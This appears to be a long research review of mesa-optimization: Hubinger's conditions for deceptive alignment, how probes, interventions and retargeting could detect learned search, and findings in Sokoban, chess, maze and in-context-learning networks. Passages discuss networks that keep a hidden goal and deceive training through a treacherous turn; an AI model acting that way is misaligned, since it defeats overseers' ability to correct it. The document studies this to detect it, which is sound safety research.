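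Demski's list of Hubinger's conditions for deceptive alignment begins with an inner optimizer, whose objective must extend over many rounds of training. Hubinger uses "inner optimizer" to mean a mesa-searcher, but Demski notes that other definitions could replace this one. Restated without requiring search, the argument requires a network in which a lasting goal and knowledge about training jointly determine behaviour, by whatever method.

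A simple calculus example shows how a system can have a goal without searching. Suppose a system chooses how much fuel, x, to burn, with a benefit of bx and a cost of ax². It could test many values of x, or calculate the best one directly as x = b/(2a). The formula compares no candidates, but b still represents what the system values and a represents how the world works, and changing b changes the system's choice in every situation. Demski thought that separating knowledge of the goal from knowledge of the world in this way supplies "a critical ingredient for deceptive agents". Training can then raise the score by improving the system's knowledge, including its knowledge of training, while leaving the wrong goal in place.

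In 2019 he was more inclined to tie the danger to planning. He wrote that a powerful controller with no internal selection might be severely misaligned, but not through a treacherous turn that it had explicitly planned. He also warned that nobody understood mesa-optimizers well enough to be confident about this.

Demski gives a good argument that messy networks are less likely to deceive. Sustained deception needs many different actions, in many situations, that all serve one end. A network with no represented goal may pick up one bad habit, but there is little reason to expect its other bad habits to serve the same end. He did not think this was enough to stop worrying about mesa-controllers in general.

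The argument covers only networks that represent no goal at all. A network that doesn't search could still represent one, and so could a network that runs mostly on heuristics, since Bob acts mostly from habit and still plans his escape. Barnett's premise about people is also a reason not to be reassured by how narrow the definition is. If people fail the 2019 definition, then something can fail it and still hide its intentions for years from someone with the power to punish it.

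## Which claims could be tested by inspecting a network

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that a mesa-optimizer would be hard to recognize without a general definition of an optimizer or good tools for seeing inside networks. They also described an obstacle to verification, the branch of computer science that tries to prove properties of programs. The tools of the time mostly checked relations between inputs and outputs, for example that a slight change to a photograph never changes its label. Some tools could in principle check any statement about a network's activations, but someone had to write the statement first, and no "formal specification of optimization" existed.

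So even with better tools for looking inside networks, researchers would still need to turn the definition into a list of things an experiment could find or fail to find.

### What an experiment would have to find

Suppose researchers want to know whether a network that navigates mazes is planning its route. The 2019 definition and what people usually expect of a planner suggest six requirements.

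| Requirement | What a probe can show | What only an intervention can show | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate plans | Activations carry information about several routes before the agent moves | Erasing a route from the activations stops the agent from taking it | Only one route ever appears, or erasing it changes nothing |
| Transition model | Activations carry the square that each move leads to | Adding a wall to the internal map makes the candidate routes go around it | The candidate routes go through the added wall |
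| Scores | An activation rises and falls with the quality of a route | Changing where a route ends, and nothing else, changes its score | The activation follows something else, such as the size of the maze |
| Scores decide the action | The agent usually takes the route with the highest score | Raising a bad route's score makes the agent take it | The agent's choice stays the same |
| Objective that researchers can alter | Activations carry information about the goal | Replacing the goal sends the agent to the new one by a sensible route | The agent pursues the old goal or flounders |
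| Shared machinery | A probe trained on one task works on another | Disabling one component spoils planning in both tasks | Each task relies on separate components |

Two of these requirements go beyond the definition of an optimizer. A network can optimize without a transition model, and a network that can search only chess positions also qualifies. Shared machinery still matters, because the arguments from generalization and compression both rely on a procedure that works in many situations.

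The requirement of several candidates is easy to overlook. In *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, Ivanitskiy, Spies, Valentine and colleagues (2023) proposed studying small transformers trained to find the shortest path through a maze. For each square, they planned to train a probe to predict whether the path would cross it. Their mazes had no loops, so after a wrong turn the network could reach the exit only by backtracking. They reasoned that a network that chose correctly at forks must contain some information about the rest of its path.

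A network can represent its future path without having searched for it. Ivanitskiy and colleagues mention another network that seemed to solve loop-free mazes by repeatedly discarding any square with only one remaining neighbour, apart from the start and the goal. This removes the dead ends and leaves only the path. A probe could then read the whole path before the first move, although the network never compared or scored paths. Mazes with loops make a better test, because discarding dead ends can leave several paths, and the network would still have to pick the shortest.

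Ivanitskiy and colleagues also planned to test their networks on larger mazes than those in training, where they expected a network that searches to do better than one that relies on memorization. Success on larger mazes would rule out memorization, but it could still come from another rule, such as discarding dead ends, which works at any size. The team acknowledged that it might be difficult to distinguish a sophisticated search from a crude heuristic.

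### What probes and interventions get wrong

*Searching for Search* gives an example of how a probe can mislead. Researchers trained probes to read chess concepts, such as the safety of the king, from the activations of AlphaZero's network. A probe for king safety might instead be responding to the number of pieces on the board, which strongly correlates with it. Similarly, an activation in the maze network that looks like a score for each route could be a count of the route's turns. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and reported that earlier probes had put weight on activations that merely correlated with its plan.

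An intervention can separate these possibilities, but the information in a network is so entangled that changing one item may damage many others. *Searching for Search* asks whether anyone could make a network trained on addition conclude that 2 + 2 = 5 without destroying its ability to do arithmetic. If researchers edit what they take to be a maze agent's goal and the agent starts walking into walls, they may have removed the goal or broken the network. A sensible control is a random change of the same size elsewhere in the activations. If that does as much damage, the result is weak evidence about the goal.

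Search is also hard to detect because the candidates need not look like plans. A chess player can search over threats, since any good plan has to deal with them, without listing complete sequences of moves. *Searching for Search* also points out that chess masters remember real positions by treating familiar groups of pieces as single units, an advantage that disappears when the pieces are placed at random. A network that compressed its candidates in a similar way would still be searching, but a probe trained to find individual moves might miss the search.

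### The retargeting test

Replacing the objective is the most demanding of the six requirements. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, proposed doing this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* as a way to make AI systems safe. Developers would find the network's internal concept of what they want it to pursue, such as what the user intends, then find its search process and rewire it, or set its input, so that the search aims at that concept. Shah was debating this proposal when he contrasted a system that is a search with one that only calls a search.

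Wentworth argued that this would eliminate the inner alignment problem, because developers would set the network's objective directly. He thought they would probably have to do this repeatedly during training, while the search was only partly formed. The proposal assumes that the network has a suitable concept and that the 2019 argument for mesa-optimization is correct.

The same procedure can test whether a network contains a search with a replaceable goal. In the maze with red doors, researchers would find whatever in the agent represents "something red", replace it with "something blue", and put the agent in an unfamiliar maze. A planner should find good routes to blue objects without further training. This requires predictions that remain accurate on routes the agent had no reason to take before, scores that change with the goal, and choices that follow the scores. Most interventions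 are much weaker tests. Taufeeque and colleagues edited activations and measured how often the agent made a different move that they had chosen, which shows that those activations control behaviour but not that the agent has a replaceable goal.

Finding the goal may be the hardest part, because nobody knows what form it would take in a learned search. In a hand-written search, the form is known, such as a function that evaluates positions or the coordinates of a destination. *Trying to isolate objectives* suggests looking for tests or processes that affect the weights holding the goal much more than any others. For instance, one could copy a maze agent, train the copy further towards a different goal, and see which weights change most. But some of those changes might be in heuristics that suit the new goal.

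An agent can pass an easy version of the test without searching. A thermostat doesn't search, but turning its dial changes the temperature it maintains. An agent with a learned habit of steering towards red might likewise steer towards blue after the edit. The test maze should put the blue object where the agent can't reach it by heading straight for it, for instance behind a long wall, so that the agent has to move away from the object first. Even if the agent succeeds, researchers need separate evidence that it compared alternatives, because a method that calculates the route directly could also accept a new goal.

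A network that does search can also fail this test. One commenter on Wentworth's post gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, which combines search with heuristics that are useful only for winning. If its goal were changed to having as many pawns as possible, neither its heuristics for choosing which moves to examine nor its table of solved endgames would help. It might play badly for the new goal even though its search still worked. Other heuristics, such as straight-line distance in a maze, would still be useful after a change of goal. Passing a difficult version of the test is therefore strong evidence for a general planner, but failing it is weaker evidence against search.

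Researchers could also change the wrong target. A planner may call itself on parts of a problem, giving each part its own temporary goal, and Wentworth wanted to change only the goal of the outermost call. If researchers changed an inner goal instead, the agent might walk to the blue object and then continue towards something red. Researchers who ended the experiment when the agent reached the blue object would wrongly conclude that they had changed the mesa-objective.

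### Which claims one network can settle

Even a perfect test for search would settle only some of the 2019 paper's claims. It could show whether a given network searches and, if researchers can also identify the network's objective, whether that objective differs from the one used in training. Finding search in one network would also show that training can produce a search algorithm, at least for that task and architecture. The test could also be used to check the remark about chess, since a DQN agent that played well within realistic computational limits without searching would be a counterexample.

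A single network can't show that diverse tasks or memory favour search. An agent that searches after training on varied mazes might also have searched after training on mazes that were all alike. Researchers would need to train groups of networks that differ only in the variety of their tasks, using several random sets of starting weights in each group, and compare how many networks in each group search. They would also need to match the groups on performance, since otherwise the comparison might only show that better networks search more. Testing the other conditions that Hubinger and colleagues listed, such as a penalty on running time, requires the same kind of comparison.

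Researchers could also use a series of networks to test details of the toy model. For example, at a fixed level of diversity, more training should stop increasing the amount of search once the training budget no longer limits that amount.

The inspection method could distort such a comparison. Suppose half the networks in each group search, but the method detects 90% of the searches in networks trained on varied tasks and only 30% in the others, perhaps because a more general search is easier to recognize. If the method also wrongly reports search in 5% of networks that don't search, it would report search in 47.5% of the networks trained on varied tasks and 17.5% of the rest. Task diversity would appear to make search almost three times as common, even though it had no effect.

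The minimal-circuit conjecture is different because it is about minimal circuits, not the networks that training produces. Finding a minimal circuit that searches would refute it, but inspecting ordinary trained networks can't settle it, since nobody knows whether training finds minimal circuits.

No single inspection can settle whether advanced systems will tend to search. Finding search in the most capable system available would provide only one example, and finding none would not refute the claim, because Hubinger and colleagues never said how common search should be. Inspecting a series of increasingly capable systems would provide better evidence, but only if later systems resemble earlier ones. In *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, Hobbhahn and Peigné (2023) argued that transformers are more likely to rely on messy heuristics than on a clean search, but said they would need to rethink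 their arguments if architectures became more recurrent. To make the forecast testable, someone would have to say which systems count as advanced and what proportion of them they expect to search.

### What a null result is worth

If researchers look for search in a network and find none, how far they should change their minds depends on how often their method finds search when it is there. Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let p be the probability of search before the inspection, d the chance that the method detects a real search, and f the chance that it reports one where there is none. After a negative result, the probability of search is

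p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose 500 of 1,000 networks search, so p is 50%, and f is 5%. The method correctly gives a negative result for 475 of the 500 networks that don't search. If it detects only 30% of the networks that search, it also gives a negative result for the other 350. The probability of search after a negative result is then 350 out of 825, or about 42%. If the method detects 90% of the networks that search, it misses 50, and the probability falls to about 10%.

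A positive result from the weaker method raises the probability of search from 50% to about 86%, because the method gives positive results for 150 networks that search and 25 that don't. A positive result from the stronger method raises it to about 95%. An insensitive method can therefore provide good evidence for search even though its negative results are very weak evidence against it.

These detection rates are illustrative. Researchers could estimate real ones by testing their methods on networks known to contain a search, such as TreeQN, whose designers built one in. A method that worked on those networks might still do worse on a learned search, which could be much less tidy.

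*Searching for Search* gives a reason to expect low rates. Experiments tend to test something narrower than the intended hypothesis. Researchers may want to know whether a network proposes candidates, but linear probes only test whether it proposes them in a format the probes can detect.

Repeating a weak test helps only if each attempt could catch a search that the others missed. Seven independent negatives from the 30% method would lower the probability from 50% to about 10%, roughly as far as one negative from the 90% method. But if the candidates are in a format that no linear probe can read, seven linear-probe experiments will all miss them and provide no more evidence than one. Using different methods would be better. *Searching for Search* recommends measuring many things at once instead of designing each experiment to answer one yes-or-no question.

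A looser definition of search would produce fewer negative results, but it would also make positive results weaker evidence that a network searches. Hobbhahn and Peigné note that one could argue a transformer's attention layer already meets the 2019 definition, because it weighs many parts of the input and draws most on a few, but they find this an unhelpful way to think about transformers. If a test based on a loose definition detected 90% of the networks that search but also flagged half of those that don't, a positive result would raise the probability that a network searches from 50% to only 64%.

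### Whether the hypothesis can fail

Critics could object that the hypothesis predicts nothing if its defenders can discount every null result by saying the search took a form the method couldn't detect.

The complaint that inspection cannot refute the paper's claims is largely right about the claim that some network will learn to search. One clear example would confirm that claim, but failing to find search in any number of networks would not refute it. The complaint applies less to the claim that diverse tasks make search more common. A well-designed comparison could find that search is no more common in networks trained on diverse tasks than in networks trained on narrow ones, or even that it is less common.

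Whether inspection can test the claim that a particular network performs search depends on what the claim's defenders commit to beforehand. If they accept that a method would detect search 90% of the time when it is present, they have to lower their estimate a lot when the method finds nothing. If they specify neither a detection rate nor a definition of search, no result can count against the claim. The broader meaning of search, as general problem-solving, makes a negative result easier to explain away. If an experiment finds no candidate plans, a defender can say that they never expected the network to list any. That view may be reasonable, but it needs its own test, such as retargeting, and the defender should state it before seeing the results.

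Supporters of the rival view also need to make testable claims, and Hobbhahn and Peigné tried to do so with a list of "falsifiable predictions". They predicted that networks trained on small versions of the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, would not rediscover either of the usual exact methods. These are recursion and dynamic programming, which builds the answer from solutions to smaller problems. They also predicted that GPT-3 would use different circuits to suggest moves in Go and in chess, although the same kind of tree search can play both. Comparing those circuits would help show whether a network reuses the same machinery for different tasks.

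Hobbhahn and Peigné's predictions about trained networks are more specific than those in the 2019 paper, but they are still somewhat hard to disprove. They expected the knapsack networks to use "heuristics that have aspects of the optimization procedure", which could describe almost any untidy search. They also thought that existing transformers already did a little mesa-optimization and that larger ones would do more, so finding a few search-like parts would not clearly count against their predictions.

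The knapsack prediction is still useful because one co-author said that finding dynamic programming in a network trained on knapsack problems would change his view "quite a bit". A commenter expected to find it if the network had more layers than the problem's maximum weight, and perhaps an approximate version if it had fewer. Training knapsack networks of several depths and inspecting them would therefore test two conflicting predictions made in advance.

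## What was found inside networks that play Sokoban, chess and mazes

The strongest evidence that training can produce a search comes from networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player must push every box in a walled grid onto a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible to finish. Such a mistake may matter only many moves later, which makes the game a popular test of planning.

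In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network to play Sokoban. They gave it no simulator of the game and no planning procedure. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation. It also keeps activations from one move to the next, and Hubinger and colleagues expected this kind of memory to favour search.

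The network rivalled systems with a built-in planner, such as MuZero, and did better with more time. *Interpreting learned search* (2025), by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, reports that the network's solve rate rose by 4.7% when it received the opening position ten times before its first move. In 2024 the same group found that a network of this design learns to take extra time without prompting. Their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, show that it often paces in circles near the start of a level before it moves a box.

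Extra time would also help a network that uses heuristics to refine a rough guess in stages, so this behaviour doesn't show that the network plans. Two groups have since examined the network's internals.

### Plans that researchers could read and change

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own network of this design. They counted an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. A Sokoban move affects only nearby squares, so they guessed that the network would store its plan square by square. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never".

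The smaller probes read only the 32 activations at a single square in one layer and had 160 parameters each, so they could do little of the planning themselves. They did far better than probes that read the board directly. Their predictions, when drawn on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though often with a flaw such as a missing step. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, the predictions became more accurate over the 15 extra passes through the layers. The network was evidently still working on its plan, which would explain why extra time helps.

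To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They edited the activations along the short route so that they represented it as never used, and marked only the first step of the long route. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases when the route was for walking, and 56% to 81% when it was for pushing a box, depending on the layer edited. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 28% to 34% of the walking levels and 4% to 32% of the pushing levels. The edits did more than force a single move, because the network had to fill in the rest of the long route itself.

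The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker. In some levels, the probes first showed a direct route that was blocked and then a longer one that worked. Bush and colleagues call such cases suggestive because they come from looking at examples. A network could also abandon a blocked route without scoring it.

Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they measured how well the probes could read its plan and how many more of 1,000 levels it solved when given five moves of extra thinking time. Both rose together, as expected if extra time helps by improving the plan. But a network acquires many abilities early in training, so the interventions are better evidence.

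Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a residual network that plays Sokoban. Such a network has no memory between moves, so planning may not require it. They found similar evidence in a recurrent network that plays a small version of Pac-Man, but left open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own network of the same design on 900,000 levels. It has 1.28 million parameters, about 1% as many as the smallest version of GPT-2. They traced the plan through both the network's weights and its activations, so they could explain how a plan forms as well as where the network stores it.

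Each layer contains 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers that roughly matches the board. Taufeeque and colleagues call 59 of the 96 channels path channels. Thirty of these each represent a box or the agent moving in one direction, and the other 29 combine directions. A high number at a square in a "box right" channel means the network will push a box on that square to the right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover moves 10 to 50, so the network can plan to push two boxes through the same square in different directions at different times.

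Suppose a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. The network starts by activating short stretches of path at both ends, forward from the box and backward from the target. It then lengthens each stretch one square at a time using kernels, which are small grids of weights applied at every square. Some kernels extend a path in a straight line, while others turn it by passing the activation to a channel for a different direction. The straight-line kernels are stronger, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue straight. The kernels act as a transition model because they encode the fact that a box pushed down ends up one square lower.

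Walls and targets add negative activation that stops a path from growing through them. If a path reaches a dead end, the kernels that extended it carry the negative values back along it, weakening it until another branch can take over. In one large level, Taufeeque and colleagues forced the activations at a wall to be positive, and the network planned a route through it. They repeated the edit in cases from 512 levels where part of a plan was about to fade next to a negative square. The edit prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels but only 48.9% for the short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative activations in the short-term channels.

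One of those uses is choosing between routes. At any square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another, and only the strongest stays active. The two routes in the example start out about equally active, but within two moves the route that begins by going down has suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the weights that connect the two directions, both routes stayed active.

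Taufeeque and colleagues also tested how much the network relies on information stored in its path channels. They replaced the activations in a group of channels with those from a network that had processed only the previous position, which erased anything computed earlier. This reduced the solve rate by 57.6% for the 59 path channels and by 10.5% for the other 37. Most of the difference remains when the groups are the same size, since the same edit to a random 37 of the path channels reduced the solve rate by 41.3%. The 10.5% drop still matters because the researchers could not interpret 21 of the other 37 channels, and they think some of the channels they don't understand supply heuristics for harder levels.

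In a separate test on 10,000 moves, the researchers edited channels to make the agent choose a different move. Editing the box and agent channels together worked 88.1% of the time. Editing only the box channels worked 86.3% of the time. Editing only the agent channels worked 53.2% of the time, partly because those channels only matter when the agent isn't pushing a box. Editing the channels that hold just the next move worked about 99% of the time, but those channels are so close to the output that this is little evidence about planning.

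The result seems to hold across training runs. Four more networks with different starting weights developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most of them showed the same suppression between directions. In the main network, that suppression appeared rather suddenly, between about 10 million and 19 million steps into a run of 2 billion, and kept growing stronger afterwards.

### Where its planning breaks down

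The activations fade as a path gets longer, and on large boards the network can't extend a plan beyond about 10 to 15 squares. It solves a zigzag level on boards up to 15 squares wide and fails on larger ones. It trained only on boards 10 squares wide, so training did little to reward longer plans.

Taufeeque and colleagues partly repaired this by making the weights that update and maintain the hidden state 1.2 times as strong. The network then solved zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide, and another level on a board 40 squares wide. With a factor of 1.4, its plan got stuck in a loop. The repair is good evidence that they had identified the cause of the failure. Without the repair, the search carries over to somewhat larger boards but not to much larger ones, which limits the claim that search generalizes.

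This Sokoban network plans for each box separately and has no single representation of a future board. A textbook search would instead treat each complete arrangement of the boxes as one state and compute which arrangement follows from each push. Because boxes can block each other, the network must coordinate its plans for them, but Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how it decides when to switch from one box to another.

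The network also represents a plan and its value with the same numbers, because the strength of a route's activation determines whether that route survives. To find out what this strength measures, the researchers planted two partial routes in the network's activations, one 13 squares long in total and the other 7. When both were two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer route, which arrived with a higher activation. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one. It apparently chooses whichever route connects first, regardless of length. On ordinary levels this is usually the shorter route, because paths grow one square at a time.

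### Whether this is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues wrote that their work "answers agentic mesa-optimizer existence in the affirmative", citing the network's planning process and its learned value function. The 2019 definition requires the network itself to search through candidates for ones that score well on an explicitly represented objective.

| Part of the definition | Evidence for | Evidence against |
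|---|---|---|
| The network's own weights carry out the search | It has no built-in planner or simulator, and the kernels are in its weights | Little |
| It searches among candidates | Two routes for one box can be active at once | The candidates are pieces of routes, not complete solutions |
| It scores the candidates | Dead ends weaken a route, and the strongest route wins | The score is the strength of the route itself |
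| The score determines the choice | Without suppression between directions, both routes remain | The winner may simply be the first route to connect |
| The objective is explicit | Some channels mark the targets, and paths stop there | Nothing separate from the plan states what makes a plan good |

The first two parts are fairly well supported, but the objective is harder to identify. A critic could say that the network extends paths from both ends and selects the first to connect. On this view, the mechanism usually produces good results without consulting an objective.

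This criticism would also apply to breadth-first search, a standard search algorithm that explores outward from its starting point and returns the first route to reach the goal. It doesn't score routes beyond checking whether each one has reached the goal. If that check is enough of an objective, the Sokoban network has something similar in the channels that mark targets. The 2019 paper doesn't settle whether such a check is enough.

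Taufeeque and colleagues list four components of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a transition model, a heuristic for what to explore, and a value function. They say the network lacks a unified representation of states. Elsewhere, they describe the transition model and the value function more cautiously. In the conference slides, they say that the network has "sort of a value function", although they still call it a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer. In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, they claim only "part of a learned transition model" and a "planning-like algorithm", and don't mention a value function.

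This network seems to have learned to search, and it seems to be a mesa-optimizer if the definition allows an objective that is mixed in with the plan. The word "agentic" adds less than it appears to. Training took away 0.1 points for every step, but the network ignores length when choosing between routes, so its internal criterion differs slightly from the base objective. Behaviour alone would hardly reveal this difference on ordinary levels. The difference is harmless, and the network's separate estimate of future reward probably does take length into account, by counting the active squares in its path channels.

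Neither group has tried the retargeting test, which requires redirecting the same machinery to a different goal, such as lining up the boxes along a wall.

If Guez's original networks worked like these later copies, learned search already existed in January 2019, five months before "Risks from Learned Optimization" appeared. Hubinger and colleagues thought a mesa-optimizer would probably still need an artificial setup. Guez and colleagues did choose a task that rewards planning and a network that suits it, but they were trying to train the network to play Sokoban well.

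### Looking ahead in chess

The 2019 paper's most concrete prediction was that a DQN agent good at chess would "plausibly" have to learn something like a tree search. Hubinger also suspected that AlphaZero's policy network, the part that suggests moves, already did some search.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) reported the first evidence from inside such a network. They studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an engine similar to AlphaZero, with its tree search removed. The network has 109 million parameters and chooses a move after passing the position once through 15 layers, yet it is rated above 2600 on Lichess, an online chess site.

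Jenner and colleagues wanted positions where simple heuristics were unlikely to be enough. They started with 900,000 puzzles that each have one winning move and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network failed. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third.

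If Leela chooses the knight move because of the checkmate, its activations at h4 should matter before anyone has moved. To test this, the researchers made a small change to the board, chosen to alter Leela's preferred move but have little effect on the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original board and replaced the activations at one square with those from the changed board. In the tenth layer, doing this at the third move's destination reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among 61 less relevant squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55, which would lower 50% to about 37%.

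Leela is a transformer that moves information between squares of the board through components called attention heads. One head often carried information from the destination square of the third move to that of the first. The researchers cut this connection by setting a single number to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

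Other heads link squares by the way a particular piece moves. When the researchers stopped the rook heads from reading h4 in puzzles like the example, Leela could no longer use information about what a rook would attack from there. On puzzles whose solution continued past the third move, cutting the heads for the relevant piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Cutting heads for other pieces made little difference. A probe predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

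These results are strong evidence of look-ahead, in the sense that Leela's first move depends on information about a later one. Search also requires comparing alternatives. Someone who recognizes a familiar checkmate may know where the rook will end up without considering any other line of play. Jenner and colleagues make the same distinction and say they didn't test whether Leela compares lines of play.

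The puzzles also may not represent ordinary play. In 83% of them, compared with 47% in the original collection, the opponent replies on the square where the first move landed, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. Shah could therefore still be right that heuristics can account for skilled play in most positions, but the results count against a version of his view in which the heuristics look only at the current board.

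Leela is also an imperfect test of the 2019 prediction because its developers trained it to match the results of tree searches by an earlier model, whereas a DQN agent learns from reward. Training a network to imitate a search encourages some look-ahead unusually directly, so a network that learns chess only from winning and losing might not develop it.

### Longer lines and a second option

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the Leela experiments to longer puzzles. Activations at the fifth move's destination square affected the first move in most types of puzzle. Activations at the destination of the seventh move, the player's own fourth, had a small effect, and a probe could predict that move only slightly better than a probe on a random network could.

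The attention head Jenner and colleagues found also carried information back from the fifth move, and sometimes from the seventh. It responded to the pattern of squares, most strongly when a capture on the destination square came just before the move in question, wherever this occurred in the line. It was more active when checkmate was near, while another head played a larger part in positions without a checkmate. This evidence fits both views of the network. We would expect a general procedure to use one mechanism at several depths, but relying on particular patterns of captures and checkmates looks more like a set of specialized rules.

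Cruz then tested the missing requirement, whether Leela considers more than one line. The test needed positions where Leela gave each of two first moves at least a 30% probability and where both moves had a clear continuation. Only 609 of about four million puzzles qualified. Disturbing the activations at the third move's destination in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line, whichever line was disturbed.

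This is closer to search than anything in the earlier study, because the network's support for each of two candidate moves appears to depend on what would happen later. However, the comparison may be simple. Leela's probabilities must add up to 100%, so anything that weakens one move makes the others more likely. The network could assess each line separately and compare them only at its output, as every policy network does with its possible moves. Whether that counts as search depends on how much of the comparison must happen inside the network, which the 2019 definition doesn't specify.

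Cruz concedes that the experiments can't determine whether Leela is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. The experiments also don't show a tree search, in which the network would branch again after each reply and carry the results back. Hubinger's suspicion that such networks do some search has gained support, but the claim that good play requires something like a tree search hasn't yet been properly tested.

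### A maze network that fills in dead ends

The Sokoban research grew out of an attempt to find a mesa-optimizer in a simpler network. In February 2023, a researcher trained a recurrent network on 9×9 mazes and then ran it on a 33×33 maze. The network received a picture of the maze and had to color the path between two marked squares white and everything else black. During training, the researcher scored its output after a random number of passes, so it had to produce a usable answer quickly.

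Pictures of the maze network's output after each pass suggested that it uses a simple method called dead-end filling. The network marks the two endpoints as positive and the dead ends as negative, and both marks spread along the corridors. At a junction, spreading pauses until marks have arrived from all but one branch. If any of them is positive, a positive mark continues down the last branch. Otherwise, a negative one does. Eventually only the path between the two endpoints is positive. The evidence for this method is much weaker than the evidence for the Sokoban network, because it comes from watching the output and not from tracing or editing the weights.

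The negative marks resemble the way the Sokoban network prunes a blocked path. But these mazes contain no loops, so the network never has to choose between routes. The Sokoban network needs suppression between directions because a box can often reach a target in more than one way.

The maze network will connect any two squares, and in that sense it is a learned optimizer that can be given new goals. Moving an endpoint changes the path it marks, as it would for a planner. But its range of goals is very narrow, since it has no way to look for a route that avoids a certain area or passes through a third square. It also doesn't meet the 2019 definition of an optimizer, because it doesn't compare possible paths.

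## What was found inside transformers trained on prediction

Unlike the Sokoban networks, language models learn mostly by predicting text, a kind of training the 2019 paper barely discussed. Researchers have tested the paper's ideas most directly on much smaller transformers, many of which predict numbers instead of words.

### Gradient descent on a prompt

A language model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) report in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* that a transformer can do this by running its own optimization algorithm on the prompt.

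Researchers trained transformers on sequences in which a hidden rule turns each item into the next. In the simplest version, the rule is a matrix, and the researchers sampled a new one for every sequence. The networks therefore couldn't memorize the rule and had to infer it from the earlier items in the sequence.

For illustration, suppose the items are single numbers, the rule is to multiply by some fixed m, and the sequence so far is 1, 2, 4. Gradient descent can start from m = 0 and reduce the squared error on the numbers so far:

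½[(2 − m)² + (4 − 2m)²].

With a step size of 0.1, the first three steps raise m to 1, 1.5 and 1.75. The prediction for the next number rises from 0 to 4, then 6, then 7, approaching the correct answer of 8.

A transformer can take such a step in its attention layers, which gather information from earlier positions. For each earlier pair of neighbours, a simplified attention layer can multiply the first number by the current one and then by the second. It then adds up the results for all the pairs. Here the sum is (1 × 4) × 2 + (2 × 4) × 4 = 40. Multiplying by the step size gives 4, the same prediction as after one step of gradient descent.

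When von Oswald and colleagues trained networks with one such layer, the learned weights almost exactly matched this account's prediction. In deeper networks of the same simplified kind, they could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with 16 and lose almost no accuracy. However, they found the compressed version hard to interpret as optimization.

The evidence for standard transformers is less direct. Probes predicted the next item more accurately from later layers than from earlier ones, as expected if each layer improves the estimate. A seven-layer network's error also fell with sequence length in almost the same way as the error of seven steps of the proposed algorithm. This is weaker evidence than the match between weights in the one-layer case, because a different procedure with the same accuracy would produce the same error curve.

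### An optimizer with nothing to plan

The 2019 paper counts gradient descent as an optimizer, so a transformer that runs gradient descent on a prompt is a mesa-optimizer. The case is weakest for a single layer, because one step from a fixed starting guess is only a weighted sum and doesn't compare possible answers. Several layers that repeatedly improve an estimate are closer to a search, but they still only have to compute the direction that reduces the error, not the error itself.

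The mesa-objective is also very different from the one in the maze with red doors. It ranks possible rules for continuing a sequence rather than states of the world. The account of deceptive alignment requires an objective that extends over many rounds of training, but this one covers only the current prompt.

An internal objective of this kind can still fit a new task badly. Von Oswald and colleagues gave their trained networks regression problems in which inputs and answers alternated. The networks learned from the examples, but less well than they could have, because they treated every neighbouring pair as an example of the rule, including each answer and the unrelated input after it. Adding a trained separator between examples improved the results considerably. This resembles pseudo-alignment on a small scale, since the networks kept fitting neighbouring pairs in a setting where half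 of them were meaningless.

Whether large language models work this way is less clear. Von Oswald and colleagues concede that their sequences are far from language, because they consist of continuous numbers and lack its deep hierarchical structure. Induction heads are also a rival explanation for in-context learning. These two-layer circuits find earlier items similar to the current one and predict what followed them. Both mechanisms need an early layer that copies each item to the next position, so researchers can't tell which one a language model uses just by finding this copying.

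One critic had argued that gradient descent was very unlikely to build an internal optimization algorithm because doing so would be prohibitively difficult, and that evolution had an advantage because genes could specify looping algorithms more easily than weights could. The critic withdrew this argument because of evidence that transformers run something like gradient descent internally, but still doubted that such an algorithm produces all or most of a transformer's output.

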